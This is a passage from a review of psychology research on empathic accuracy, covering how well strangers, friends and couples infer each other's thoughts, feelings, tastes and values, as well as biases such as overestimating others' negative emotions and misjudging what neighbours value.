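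Judges also do not differ very much from one another. In the study of new mothers, differences between judges accounted for 7% of the variation in scores and differences between thoughts for 19%. Differences between the mothers accounted for almost none, and the rest was unexplained. These figures imply that a judge two standard deviations better than average would score about 38 in the long run. Hodges and Kezer attributed 11% of the variation to judges, 11% to thoughts and 8% to targets. In an encyclopedia entry on empathic accuracy, Ickes and Schmid Mast write that there is no consistent support for the belief in "empathic superstars" who read minds perfectly.

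### What friends know

The ten-point advantage of friends over strangers could come from easier conversation, similarity, or knowledge of each other's lives. Lewis and colleagues describe how Stinson and Ickes tried to separate these explanations in 1992 by comparing pairs of male friends with pairs of male strangers. The friends were more accurate, but neither their similarity nor their livelier conversation explained the difference. Stinson and Ickes attributed it to what the friends remembered from earlier conversations. These memories helped most when the target was thinking about events somewhere else, which a stranger would have had little chance of following. In 2003 Thomas and Fletcher found that dating partners were more accurate than friends, and friends more accurate than strangers.

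Friends aren't always more accurate than strangers, however. Hancock and Ickes (1996), in *Empathic Accuracy*, had a friend of the target listen in while the target talked to a stranger. The friend inferred the target's thoughts and feelings no more accurately than that stranger or another stranger who only observed. Perhaps people who have just met seldom talk about anything that takes a friend's private knowledge to understand.

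The listening friend presumably knew much more than either stranger about what the target cared about in life, but that knowledge brought no advantage. So the procedure can measure how well a judge follows passing thoughts and feelings, but neither a low score nor a high one is evidence of how well the judge knows the target's lasting priorities. A judge can see that a student is bored, for example, without knowing what the student would make sacrifices for.

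Longer-married couples don't seem to read each other more accurately than newlyweds. Ickes and Schmid Mast list the belief that they do as unsupported. How much better people read friends than strangers may depend on culture. In the three studies in *Inferring the Emotions of Friends Versus Strangers*, East Asians were more accurate than European Americans about friends' emotions and less accurate about strangers' emotions. The paper's explanation is that people from Eastern cultures pay more attention to those they have a relationship with and less to those they don't.

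Judges can also learn enough about a stranger during a single film to infer the stranger's thoughts more accurately. In 1999 Gesn and Ickes showed judges a person discussing a personal problem, with the segments either in their original order or shuffled. Judges who saw the original order were more accurate, apparently because they had formed a picture of the person, but only about thoughts that fitted the conversation at that point.

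### Words, voice and picture

Gesn and Ickes found that judges who could hear a target's words inferred the target's thoughts and feelings about equally well with or without the picture. Judges who saw the picture but heard speech filtered until the words were unintelligible did much worse. However, filtered speech is distorted and irritating to listen to, which alone could have lowered their scores.

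Hall and Schmid Mast therefore separated the words from the voice. Each judge received either the full film, the soundtrack, a written transcript or the film without sound. Some were told to infer thoughts and feelings, the standard instruction, and others only thoughts or only feelings. The table shows their average scores, converted to the 100-point scale. Each average comes from 11 to 24 judges.

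| What judges received | Infer thoughts and feelings | Infer thoughts | Infer feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full film | 28 | 23 | 28 |
| Soundtrack only | 28 | 22 | 25 |
| Transcript only | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Silent film | 13 | 15 | 17 |

Under the standard instruction, judges scored almost the same with the soundtrack alone as with sound and picture together, but about nine points lower with only the words. Tone of voice evidently carries information that a transcript lacks, and a language model that receives only text has to judge without it. Judges did worst with the silent film, but still scored above the baseline of 6.

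The instructions also seem to have changed what judges paid attention to. Under the standard instruction, the moments that were easy to judge from the transcript were mostly the same ones that were easy to judge from the full film (a correlation of .90 across the 16 moments). The correlation between the silent film and the full film was .47 when judges were looking for feelings and −.06 when they were looking for thoughts. Sixteen moments are too few for precise correlations, but the pattern fits the beliefs of 19 adults whom Hall and Schmid Mast surveyed. Ten thought body language expresses feelings more than thoughts, nine thought it expresses both equally, and none thought it expresses thoughts more.

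The procedure may exaggerate the importance of words. Targets write their reports while watching the film, so they hear themselves speak again. A woman who hears herself complain about the traffic may conclude that she was thinking about traffic, and a judge who relied on the same words would get credit for agreeing with her. The researchers told targets to report only thoughts they distinctly remembered having during the conversation, which should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it.

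Hodges and Kezer directly measured how much people relied on words. Raters graded how closely each guess matched what the man in the film was saying aloud. Closer matches tended to be more accurate, especially when the man was saying what he was thinking. The men had little reason to hide their thoughts, so the finding is weaker evidence about people who do.

### Stereotypes as a source of accuracy

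Lewis and colleagues used the films of new mothers to test whether stereotypes help judges guess what the mothers were thinking. One group of raters graded how typical each mother's thoughts were of new mothers in general, and another group graded how typical each judge's guesses were. Raters graded the thought that a newborn is exhausting and leaves little time for oneself as very typical, but not one mother's sadness that her old self had disappeared.

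Stereotypical guesses were more accurate, particularly when the thought was also stereotypical. The researchers' statistical model gives expected scores for typical and untypical guesses and thoughts, meaning those one standard deviation more or less stereotypical than average. A typical guess about a typical thought has an expected score of about 35, and an untypical guess about the same thought only 18. For untypical thoughts, the expected scores are 25 and 21. Typical guesses therefore had a small advantage even when the mother's thought was untypical, perhaps because a judge who expects something unusual usually expects the wrong thing.

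The judges could have made these guesses without a stereotype. If a mother says she hasn't slept, a judge who just listens to her will also guess that she is tired. Lewis and colleagues allowed for this by having other raters estimate how easy each thought was to infer from the film, and the results hardly changed. But the researchers did not control which judges used stereotypes, so they can't be sure that stereotypes caused the accuracy.

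Stereotypes of new mothers are mostly kind and often true. Hodges and Kezer chose Middle Eastern men as targets because they expected American stereotypes of them to be hostile and false. They predicted that stereotypical guesses would be less accurate, but those guesses were more accurate. When another 60 students listed the stereotypes they knew, their list included negative claims, but also claims that such men are good and kind or like spicy food. So the study did not really test what happens when a stereotype is mostly wrong.

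A stereotype works like a base rate for a group, so it can raise empathic accuracy without any insight into the individual.

### Overestimating how strongly others feel

A person may correctly see that someone is angry but misjudge how angry they are. In *Directional bias in interpersonal emotion perception*, Genzer, Rubin and colleagues examined this with a preliminary survey and seven studies, involving 2,866 people in all. The 403 survey respondents thought they judged the strength of other people's emotions fairly accurately, but that others underestimated the strength of theirs.

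The studies instead found that people overestimate others' negative emotions. In the first, 201 Americans read short accounts of negative or neutral experiences and rated the writers' emotions from 1 to 7. They rated negative emotions 0.40 points higher on average than the writers had, and positive emotions about the same. When 1,219 Israelis watched films of people telling emotional stories, they overestimated negative emotions by 0.74 points and positive ones by 0.11. The bias also appeared in live conversations between 115 pairs of strangers, with or without a camera. In another study, listeners rated the storyteller's emotions one to three days after the conversation, and their overestimates were even larger.

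Genzer and colleagues checked whether people just choose high numbers when they hear an emotional story. They examined 117 pairs in which the listeners rated their own emotions. Those ratings were about as high as the storytellers' ratings of themselves, so the bias seems specific to judging others.

Uncertainty might still explain some of it. A target who was sad but not at all disgusted will give disgust the lowest rating, so a judge who is unsure about the disgust can be wrong only by rating it too high. If many of the negative emotions on the list are absent, these errors would add up to an overestimate even if the judge had no tendency to exaggerate. A judge who knows the target well would make fewer such errors.

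Couples did show less bias. In a 21-day diary study of 100 Israeli couples with a new baby, partners overestimated each other's negative emotions only slightly, by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.52 for the Americans who rated strangers' negative emotions from written accounts. A study of 80 other couples found a difference in the same direction that was not statistically significant. But the couples rated general mood, while the Americans rated feelings about a particular event, so familiarity may not fully explain the difference.

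All of these figures depend on the targets' own ratings being correct. If people play down their distress to seem strong, judges who estimate it correctly will appear to overestimate it. Genzer and colleagues acknowledge this but think it is unlikely to explain a bias that appears in so many settings, since people sometimes exaggerate their distress too.

### When people would rather not know

In the diary study, people felt their partners were most responsive when the partners slightly overestimated their negative emotions. People felt less cared for when their partners made large errors in either direction. So couples might not be happier if they read each other perfectly, and they may prefer not to know some things.

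In 1995 Simpson, Ickes and Blackstone had dating couples discuss how attractive they found other people. People whose relationships were threatened by the discussion were less accurate about their partners' thoughts and feelings. Psychologists call this motivated inaccuracy, meaning that a person misses something because noticing it would hurt. The scores fit that explanation but do not prove it, because people too upset to concentrate would also guess worse. The scores also do not show whether the wrong guesses were more comforting than the truth.

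For *When Accuracy Hurts, and When It Helps*, Simpson, Oriña and Ickes (2003) filmed married couples trying to solve a problem in their marriage. Both spouses then reported their own thoughts and feelings and guessed each other's. When a partner's thoughts threatened the relationship, spouses who read them more accurately felt less close to the partner afterward than before. When the thoughts were not threatening, more accurate spouses felt closer. How much the partners tried to avoid the issue explained part of both effects.

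Accuracy may not have caused the loss of closeness. A husband who sneers at his wife makes his contempt easy to read, and the sneer could hurt her whether or not she knew exactly what he was thinking. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that more accurate judges have happier relationships.

A motive or a fixed belief can also bias people's guesses. Ickes told Bye that men who abused their wives tended to believe that women constantly have critical, rejecting thoughts about men. When these men watched a distraught woman describe her marriage to a therapist, they felt contempt, while other men felt sympathy, and they inferred her thoughts less accurately.

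People often most want to know what others think of them. Vorauer, Hodges and Hall (2025), in *Thought-Feeling Accuracy in Person Perception and Metaperception*, argue that research on empathic accuracy should pay more attention to how people infer these thoughts. They regard systematic errors about how others see us as an important and preventable source of harmful misunderstandings. Participants who watch a film of strangers have no personal stake in what the strangers are thinking, so their accuracy may be a poor guide to how well people read each other in an argument at home.

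## Couples predicting each other's likes and choices

Long-married couples don't seem to read each other's passing thoughts better than newlyweds do. They might be better at predicting each other's tastes, because tastes last and someone who has cooked for a spouse for forty years has seen their reaction to thousands of meals. *Older but not wiser* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd, 2010) compared 38 younger couples, aged 24 on average and together for about two years, with 20 older couples, aged 69 on average and together for about 41 years.

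The partners sat in separate cubicles. Each rated 40 dishes, 40 films and 38 kitchenette designs from 1 ("don't like it at all") to 4 ("like it very much"), then predicted the other's ratings. The researchers chose unusual items, such as a Camembert omelette with chanterelles, so that participants would have to reason from what they knew of their partner's tastes instead of remembering an earlier remark.

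Predictions exactly matched the partner's rating 40.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Younger couples scored 42.2% and older couples 36.5%.

A stricter baseline than random guessing is to always give the most common rating among people of the target's age, which would have been right 40.6% of the time for younger targets and 44.1% for older ones. Younger couples beat that by less than two percentage points, and older couples fell almost eight points short. The comparison is slightly unfair to the couples, because the researchers calculated the most common ratings from the same answers that the judges were trying to predict. But older judges had a fairly good idea of their peers' tastes, better than younger judges did, and still predicted their own partners less accurately. When the researchers later asked people to guess how an average person of their partner's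 age and sex would rate each item, older judges picked the most common rating for 44.4% of items and younger judges for only 33.4%.

Older partners would have done nearly as well by copying their own ratings, which matched their partner's on 34.3% of items. Across both age groups, people correctly predicted their partner's rating on 57.4% of the items where the two agreed and 31.2% of those where they differed.

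### Why the older couples did worse

Less stable tastes do not explain why older couples predicted each other less accurately than younger couples. Scheibehenne and colleagues invited all 116 participants to rate the items again six to eight weeks later, and 100 did. They repeated their earlier rating only 53.1% of the time, so their partners' 40.2% accuracy is better than it first appears. Younger people were somewhat more consistent (55.0%) than older people (49.9%), but when the researchers counted only the ratings that had stayed the same, the accuracy gap between the age groups grew from 5.7 percentage points to 8.9.

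Another possibility is that people in long marriages overestimate how alike they are. Older judges predicted that their partner's rating would match their own for 50.9% of items, compared with 44.4% for younger judges, although the older couples were no more similar. Splitting the items by whether the partner actually agreed makes the pattern more informative.

| How often judges predicted their own rating | Younger judges | Older judges |
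|---|---|---|
| When the partner agreed with them | 57.9% | 56.4% |
| When the partner disagreed with them | 37.2% | 48.0% |

The older judges predicted their own rating more often only where their partner disagreed. If they had only assumed more similarity, they should have done so in both rows. They seem to have been worse at telling where they and their partner differed. That may be why they projected more, since a judge who has no idea what her partner would say has little besides her own rating to base a guess on.

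This fits the explanation that couples who feel sure of each other stop paying attention. Most of the age gap came from strong likes and dislikes, which should be the easiest to notice, and the gap for weak preferences was only about two points. But paying attention may not be enough. Lerouge and Warlop (2006), in *Why It Is So Hard to Predict Our Partner's Product Preferences*, gave people feedback about a familiar person's attitudes to particular products. They took in the feedback but then based their predictions on older, less relevant knowledge of the person. A spouse could likewise hear about a partner's new taste and keep predicting from the old one.

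The older couples also differed from the younger ones in ways unrelated to how long they had been together. Their memory, hearing or eyesight may have been worse, and people of their generation may have known less about each other's tastes from the start. Researchers can't separate these explanations by comparing different couples at a single time. They would have to follow the same couples for decades.

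*Accuracy of Food Preference Predictions in Couples* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Richter, 2018) found the opposite trend in a much larger sample, a representative German panel of 2,854 people who lived with their partners and had been together for 29 years on average. Each couple rated six foods, drawn from a list of 18 that included honey, licorice and tofu sausage, on a scale from 1 to 7. Couples who had been together longer made slightly smaller errors in predicting each other's ratings. The statistical evidence for this effect was strong, but thirty more years together reduced the average error by only 0.15 points. Age made no further difference once the researchers accounted for the length of the relationship.

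The researchers suggest that the earlier result differed because the sample was small and unrepresentative, the younger couples may have been unusually accurate because their relationships were new, and the dishes were exotic. People who have shared breakfast for decades know whether their partner likes honey, but they have learned much less about whether their partner would like a Camembert omelette. That could explain why a long relationship helped only with ordinary foods, but not why the older couples did worse with exotic ones.

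Even the small improvement in the panel may not come from learning. Couples who understand each other poorly may be more likely to separate, which would raise the average accuracy of the couples who remain. The panel is still the better evidence because of its size and representativeness, and it gives little reason to expect the length of a relationship to affect accuracy much in either direction.

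The average error in the panel was 1.06 points on a seven-point scale, but a judge could have come close to that on some foods by guessing the same rating for everyone. Tofu sausage had an average rating of 1.9, so guessing the lowest rating every time would have given an average error of 0.9 points. Sliced apples averaged 5.8, so guessing the top rating every time would have given an average error of 1.2 points.

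### Confidence in knowing a partner

People think they know their partners' tastes much better than they do. In the study of dishes, films and kitchens, judges estimated that they had matched 61.7% of their partner's ratings, about 20 points more than they actually had, even though the researchers had told them that chance would give 25%. Older and younger judges were equally confident, but the older ones were less accurate, so they overestimated themselves more. Older women thought they had 69.3% right and older men 55.5%, but the women were no more accurate.

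Swann and Gill (1997), in *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy in 57 dating couples who lived apart and had been together for a year and a half on average. One partner filled out questionnaires and the other predicted the answers. For a list of 37 activities, such as cleaning their room or playing board games, the predictors thought they had matched 21.8 of their partner's ratings on average, but they had matched 10.8, or 29%, compared with 14% expected by chance. On ten questions about their partner's sexual history, they thought they had 6.1 right but had 3.6.

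More confident judges were hardly more accurate, except about self-esteem, where the correlation between confidence and accuracy was .53. It was .16 for activities, .17 for sexual history and −.09 for the partner's view of his or her own abilities and looks.

Swann and Gill conclude that confidence tends to grow with the length of a relationship while accuracy does not, but their evidence from the dating couples is mixed. Couples who had been together longer were more confident on only one of the four questionnaires, which covered sexual history. The standardized effect there was .32. The corresponding effect on accuracy was .24, not much smaller, but it was not statistically significant in a sample of 46 couples. How involved people felt in the relationship predicted confidence better than its length did. People who felt more involved were more confident on all four questionnaires, but they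 did not know the pattern of their partner's answers better on any of them.

Their second study followed 40 college roommates who had not known each other before the semester. Over six weeks, the roommates' average confidence rose from 63% to 70%, while their accuracy did not change significantly. A study of 40 people could easily miss a modest improvement, and the average correlation between predicted and actual enjoyment of activities did rise from .44 to .51. The study is therefore good evidence that confidence grows more than accuracy, but weaker evidence that accuracy doesn't improve at all.

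Swann and Gill argue that people feel confident when they have a rich picture of someone, whether or not the details bear on the question. A woman who knows her boyfriend gives to charity and goes to church may feel sure he has had few sexual partners, because she associates all three with morality. In a third study, 55 people each predicted a dating partner's answers to questionnaires and then wrote a description of the partner. Those who wrote fuller and better-connected descriptions, and who answered faster, were more confident. The partners did not take part, so the researchers could not check whether the richer pictures were also more accurate.

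Couples may be better at the predictions they need to make. A wife who can't guess how her husband would rate 37 activities might still know how he will react when she comes home late. Gill and Swann (2004), in *On What It Means to Know Someone*, report evidence for this practical accuracy, including a study in which members of a group agreed about how one of them behaves in settings familiar to the group. Such agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than a match with the person's actual behavior.

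### Why hit rates differ between studies

The newlyweds in Pollmann and Scheibehenne's study, who marked dishes on a restaurant menu, seem far more accurate than the couples who rated Camembert omelettes. The 199 newlywed couples, who had been together for almost six years on average, correctly identified 78% of the dishes their spouse would order and 62% of those the spouse would not.

Most of the difference comes from the number of possible answers. The newlyweds had only two, would order or would not, while the other couples had four. Pollmann and Scheibehenne rescored the older data, counting a prediction as right if it correctly identified whether the partner liked or disliked the item. The table combines these results with the newlyweds' and with those of another 20 couples the researchers studied. The last column shows how often a judge would be right by always giving the more common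 answer, like or dislike, for that kind of item.

| What couples predicted | Couples | Exact match on four-point scale | Right about like or dislike | Always giving the more common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual dishes | 58 | 46% | 74% | 64% |
| Little-known films | 58 | 42% | 69% | 53% |
| Kitchen designs | 58 | 33% | 58% | 59% |
| Dishes on a restaurant menu | 199 | – | 74% | 66% |
| Types of restaurant | 20 | – | 84% | 80% |
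| Vacations | 20 | – | 84% | 74% |
| Well-known films | 20 | – | 72% | 60% |

With only two possible answers, accuracy for unusual dishes rises from 46% to 74%, the same as for the newlyweds' menu. Hit rates were highest for restaurants and vacations, partly because people liked most of the options. For kitchens, couples would have done slightly better by predicting that their partner would dislike everything. Familiar items were not much easier to predict than unfamiliar ones. Couples predicted correctly for 72% of well-known films and 69% of little-known ones, though different couples rated the two sets.

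Correcting for base rates reverses the newlyweds' apparent advantage with likes. Their ratio of observed to expected hits was 1.34 for likes and 1.87 for dislikes. But as the example of Ann and Betty showed, this ratio automatically favors the rarer answer. The newlyweds correctly identified about 1.2 more likes and 1.2 more dislikes than they would have by guessing, so the reversal is no evidence that they knew more about dislikes. How often people cooked gives a better hint of specific knowledge. Spouses who rarely made dinner were 30 percentage points better at identifying likes than dislikes. The difference was only 11 points for those who cooked on most days, perhaps because they had learned which dishes their spouses disliked.

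Couples also predict strong preferences more accurately than weak ones. In the four-point study, their predictions matched 43.8% of strong likes and dislikes and 37.7% of weak ones, and among ratings that stayed the same the difference was about 13 percentage points. Strong preferences were also more stable, and people may talk about them more. Couples in the German panel also predicted extreme ratings more accurately, even though a prediction can miss an extreme rating by more than a moderate one.

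A hit rate and a correlation can give very different impressions of the same predictions. The dating couples matched only 29% of their partner's activity ratings, but their predictions had an average correlation of .57 with those ratings, because they often knew which activities their partner preferred without knowing the exact rating. When Swann and Gill compared the predictions with the answers of randomly chosen people of the partner's sex, the average correlation was still .28. The couples' advantage over these random pairs is better evidence that they knew each other as individuals than either figure alone.

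### Choices about goods and money

In recent years, economists have tested married couples in South Asia, partly because many models of the household assume that spouses know each other's preferences. In *Intrahousehold Consumption Allocation and Demand for Agency*, Afzal, d'Adda and colleagues (2020) asked married people in Pakistan to guess which goods their spouse would prefer. They often guessed no better than they did for a stranger. When choosing goods for someone else, many also disregarded what they believed or knew the other person wanted. A choice that goes against a partner's wishes is therefore weak evidence that the person choosing doesn't know those wishes.

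In an experiment in rural India, Tagat, Kapoor and Kulkarni (2025, *Private lives*) found that husbands had imperfect knowledge of their wives' preferences for common household goods. Correcting their beliefs did not change the final choices.

Saha (2026), in *Strategy and Coordination in Risky Household Decisions*, paid 887 couples in rural Bangladesh for accurate predictions of a spouse's choice of lottery. Each spouse chose one of six lotteries, ranging from a certain 125 taka to an even chance of 450 taka or nothing, and the couple split the combined winnings. The spouse who chose first predicted what the other would choose in response. Husbands were right 27% of the time and wives 23%, while random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Almost half of the predictions were off by at least two steps on the six-step scale.

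The payments make it less likely that people in this study did badly because they didn't care. But how someone responds to a partner's gamble in an unfamiliar game depends partly on strategy, and Saha did not repeat the game to see whether people would choose the same way again. Answers to a simpler question are clearer evidence of how little some spouses know. Nearly 40% of the wives and 35% of the husbands were wrong about whether their spouse had saved any money in the past year.

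### From tastes to values

None of these studies measured how well couples know each other's values, and it is hard to say whether they would do better or worse at that than at predicting likes and choices. Couples get quick, clear feedback about food, because a disliked dish goes uneaten. But a man who believes his wife would put loyalty to her family above her career may never see her have to choose, so he could be wrong for decades without finding out.

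On the other hand, couples probably talk more about money, children and religion than about kitchen design, and people may pay more attention to what they care about. Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd found that accuracy was highest for dishes, which interested their participants most, and lowest for kitchens, which interested them least. The difference remained when the researchers counted only stable ratings. But couples eat together far more often than they choose a kitchen, so the difference could come from practice rather than interest.

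Base rates also differ between tastes and values. People agree more widely about some values, such as their family's safety, than about food, so a hit rate of 40% or 74% for dishes is almost no help in estimating how accurately couples predict each other's values. To compare tastes with values, researchers would have to ask the same couples to predict both and score their distinctive accuracy on each.

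## Acquaintances' reports of a person's values

The most direct evidence about values comes from studies in which two people fill in the same questionnaire about one of them. For example, a woman reports what matters to her, a friend reports what he thinks matters to her, and researchers compare the answers. The friend is the informant, and the woman's own report is the criterion.

### Schwartz's model

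Most of these studies use a model that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. It has ten basic values in four broad groups.

| Broad value | Basic values |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to) |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement |
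| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and excitement), hedonism (pleasure) |

Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle. Neighboring values are easy to pursue together, while those on opposite sides conflict. For example, someone who wants adventure often has to break with custom, so people who rate stimulation highly tend to rate tradition low. In 2012 Schwartz and his colleagues divided the circle into 19 values.

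The usual questionnaire consists of short descriptions of imaginary people. One thinks it is important to be rich and own expensive things, and another wants to help the people around him. Targets rate how much each person is like them, and informants rate how much each person is like the target. Researchers often subtract each rater's average rating from his scores, so that the scores show which values he rated above the others, even if he tends to rate everything highly.

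Researchers usually measure agreement as a correlation across targets for one value at a time, so knowing that nearly everyone cares about their friends does not help informants.

### How closely informants and targets agree

Some psychologists expected little agreement, because one action can express several values. A man who volunteers at his church may care about tradition, his neighbors or being respected, and a friend who sees him there can't tell which.

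Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues (2014), in *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five*, found substantial agreement between people's ratings of themselves and ratings by informants who knew them well. The median correlation was .47 for the four broad values, .50 for six value factors from an Estonian questionnaire, and .51 for the Big Five personality traits. The samples were two groups of about 100 Estonians, according to *Human values and subjective well-being* (Dobewall, 2013), the dissertation that includes this study. With 100 people, a correlation of .47 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly .30 to .61, so the study can't show whether traits are slightly easier to judge than values.

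The table converts each correlation, r, into the chance that an informant's rating of a target falls on the same side of the median as the target's own rating. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, the chance for a randomly chosen target is ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π, with the angle in radians.

| Correlation | Any target | Target one standard deviation above average | Target two standard deviations above average |
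|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| .30 | 60% | 62% | 74% |
| .47 | 66% | 70% | 86% |
| .65 | 73% | 80% | 96% |

At a correlation of .47, informants would put about 66 of 100 people on the right side of the median for a value such as conservation, compared with 50 by chance. They would do much better with people whose priorities are unusual.

Correcting for measurement error raised the three medians to between .65 and .68, which would correspond to a 73% chance of being right. But a friend's actual ratings still contain that error, so anyone who relies on them has a 66% chance. The correction may also be too large. It depends on how consistently people answer the items for each value, and the items in Schwartz's short questionnaire are deliberately dissimilar so that they cover more of each value. That makes the scales look less reliable and the correction larger.

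In *Value structure and priorities*, Skimina and Cieciuch (2018) studied a larger sample of 422 Poles, nearly all in pairs who described each other. About 26% described a friend, 25% a spouse, 24% a romantic partner and 12% a sibling. Most of the others described a parent or child. Agreement on the broad values ranged from .44 for self-transcendence to .56 for conservation, similar to the Estonian results.

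Agreement was lower for the 19 narrow values, with an average correlation of .35. It was highest for hedonism (.53), tradition (.51) and wealth (.49), perhaps because these values affect how people visibly spend their time and money. The correlation was only .20 for dependability and .23 for tolerance. Dependability was one of the three values that targets rated most important, so there may have been little difference between targets for informants to notice.

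Skimina and Cieciuch also describe two earlier studies. In 2009 Lee and colleagues found that informants agreed with the people they rated as closely on Schwartz's two main value dimensions as on basic personality traits. For the ten basic values, however, the average correlation was .29, lower than for narrow personality traits. In 2016 McDonald and Letzring found that participants considered values more visible than traits, but an item-by-item comparison showed that they judged traits more accurately.

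People may also overestimate how much a person's values reveal about their personality. *Information quality in personality judgment* reports an experiment in which 344 students who did not know one another met in small groups. Some told their group three things very important to them in life, and others told three facts that set them apart. The students thought that hearing about values was more relevant to personality, but it did not make their personality judgments clearly more accurate overall. The experiment tested judgments of traits, so the students may still have learned something about each other's values.

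### Closeness and frequency of contact

The best evidence about which informants to trust comes from research on personality traits. In *An Other Perspective on Personality*, Connelly and Ones (2010) combined 263 samples, in which a total of about 44,000 people were rated. The table gives the average correlation between these people's self-ratings and the ratings of a single informant.

| Informant | Lowest and highest correlation among the Big Five |
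|---|---|
| Spouse | .40 to .50 |
| Friend | .29 to .40 |
| Parent | .28 to .36 |
| Work colleague | .14 to .24 |
| Stranger | .08 to .22 |

Colleagues agreed with targets only slightly better than strangers did, even though colleagues may see each other for forty hours a week. Parents did no better than friends, although they had usually known the target since birth. Connelly and Ones conclude that frequent contact improves accuracy somewhat, but that large gains require intimacy, including conversations in which people talk about themselves.

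Closeness helped most in judging emotional stability, which is hard to observe from outside. The correlation between self-ratings and other people's ratings rose from .08 for strangers to .43 for spouses, while for extraversion it rose from .22 to .50. Values are also partly hidden, so a colleague of ten years may know less about them than a friend of one year, though this is an inference from research on traits. Colleagues could also be right about how someone behaves at work and still disagree with his self-ratings, which may describe his whole life.

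### When the target may be wrong

Informants' ratings sometimes predict a person's behavior better than self-ratings do. In Connelly and Ones's meta-analysis, one informant's rating of conscientiousness correlated .41 with academic achievement, while self-ratings correlated .25 and .18 in two earlier meta-analyses. For job performance, the correlations were .29 for one informant's rating and .20 for self-ratings. All these figures include a correction for errors in measuring performance.

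The informants' advantage is less certain than it looks. The results for informants came from only nine samples for academic achievement and seven for job performance, and many of the informants knew the target from school or work. A principal who knows that a student gets good grades may call her conscientious for that reason. Self-ratings predicted strangers' ratings of the target's personality as well as informants' ratings did. Connelly and Ones also cite two studies in which self-ratings better predicted people's daily records of their emotions.

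In 2010 the psychologist Simine Vazire proposed that whether people judge themselves more accurately than others do depends on the trait. People are better at judging their own inner states, such as anxiety, but their friends are better at judging traits that matter to self-esteem, such as intelligence. It is hard to say which group values belong to. Only the person himself knows what he thinks about when he makes a hard choice, but he also wants to believe that his values are good. If he reports caring little about power and his wife disagrees, a researcher who uses his self-report as the benchmark will count the difference as her mistake, even if she has watched him bully his staff for years.

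The Polish informants rated targets higher on self-enhancement and lower on self-transcendence than the targets rated themselves. On a scale where 0 is a person's average rating, self-enhancement averaged −0.20 in self-ratings and −0.01 in informants' ratings, while self-transcendence averaged 0.25 and 0.10. Either the targets flattered themselves or the informants were slightly too cynical about people they loved. Personality research offers little evidence that people generally flatter themselves. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis of 152 samples, found that self-ratings and informants' ratings of the Big Five had almost the same averages, and that only strangers rated targets noticeably more harshly than the targets rated themselves. But as Skimina and Cieciuch point out, values are more morally loaded than traits, so people may be more tempted to flatter themselves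 about their values.

To settle such a disagreement, researchers would need to observe the target choosing between things he values, such as a promotion in another city and living near his parents. Even then, a single choice could have several motives.

### How agreement can exceed accuracy

An informant can agree with a target without knowing much about him as an individual. *The Perception of Family, City, and Country Values is Often Biased* (Hanel, Wolfradt and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 1,184 residents of Greater Manchester, in which older people valued achievement and stimulation less than younger people did. Age group accounted for about 10% of the variation in achievement values. A judge who knew only each resident's age group and that group's average achievement score could therefore make guesses that correlated about .32 with the residents' answers. The Polish participants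 were between 15 and 88 years old, so some of their agreement could have come from knowing what young and old people usually value.

That kind of stereotype is true on average, but false stereotypes can also produce agreement if the target and the informant both believe them. A retired man may describe himself as traditional because he assumes people his age are, and his daughter may describe him that way for the same reason.

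Averaging several informants' ratings makes them more reliable, but it does not remove errors that the informants share. Connelly and Ones estimate that a reliable average takes about five informants for extraversion and about ten for a typical trait. Two strangers' ratings of the same person's extraversion correlated .40 with each other but only .22 with the person's own rating. For agreeableness, the figures were .27 and .09. The strangers had often watched the same short piece of behavior, and Connelly and Ones suspect that they also relied on the same stereotypes.

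Targets usually choose their own informants, and Connelly and Ones think people tend to pick their closest friends even when researchers ask for any friend. A correlation of .47 is therefore probably too high for ordinary acquaintances. Close friends may also be unwilling to criticize the target. Their kindness would raise the correlations only if it varied with the targets' opinions of themselves, as it would if people who think they are unusually generous chose friends who agree.

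Friends may also repeat what the target has told them about himself. The design can therefore show that informants know how a target's view of his own priorities differs from other people's, but not, by itself, that they know what he would give up for those priorities.

### What people think most others value

When an informant knows little about someone, he has to rely on what he thinks people in general value. Hanel and colleagues tested how accurate such beliefs are. Residents of Greater Manchester rated their own values from 1 to 6 and then those of "a typical person living in Greater Manchester". Because the sample was representative, the two averages should have been about the same if people knew their neighbors' values.

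| Value | Residents' average for themselves | Residents' average for a typical resident |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.66 | 4.03 |
| Universalism | 4.51 | 3.59 |
| Conformity | 3.91 | 3.24 |
| Hedonism | 3.64 | 4.27 |
| Achievement | 3.48 | 3.85 |
| Power | 2.82 | 3.58 |

Residents thought others cared less about people's welfare than they themselves did, and more about power and pleasure. Hedonism ranked seventh of the ten values in residents' own answers but first in their picture of a typical resident, and the rank correlation between the two orders was only .27. When the Polish participants described someone close to them, the average order of the 19 values correlated .95 with the order in those people's own answers.

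Uncertainty could explain part of the error, but residents also had mistaken beliefs about their neighbors' values. People who don't know what others value may guess near the middle of the scale, which makes their estimates too low for popular values and too high for unpopular ones. But the residents' estimate for hedonism was farther from the middle (3.5) than the true average was, and their estimate for conformity was below the middle although the true average was above it.

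The neighbors' self-ratings might be wrong instead. If everyone exaggerates how much they care about others, residents could be judging their neighbors accurately. The Polish results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Close informants rated targets' self-transcendence only 0.15 points lower than the targets did, while the gaps in Manchester were 0.63 points for benevolence and 0.92 for universalism. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions of the questionnaire and close informants may also overrate the targets.

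Hanel and colleagues also studied smaller samples from other countries. In Germany, 210 students rated power 2.94 on average for themselves, 2.93 for their families and 4.94 for their country. For Brazilians, they used a different model of values, with a scale from 1 to 7, and compared people's estimates with representative surveys. The 105 participants asked about Brazil greatly underestimated how much their compatriots cared about beauty, knowledge and maturity (3.97 against an actual 5.56), but were nearly right about power, prestige and success (4.96 against 4.83).

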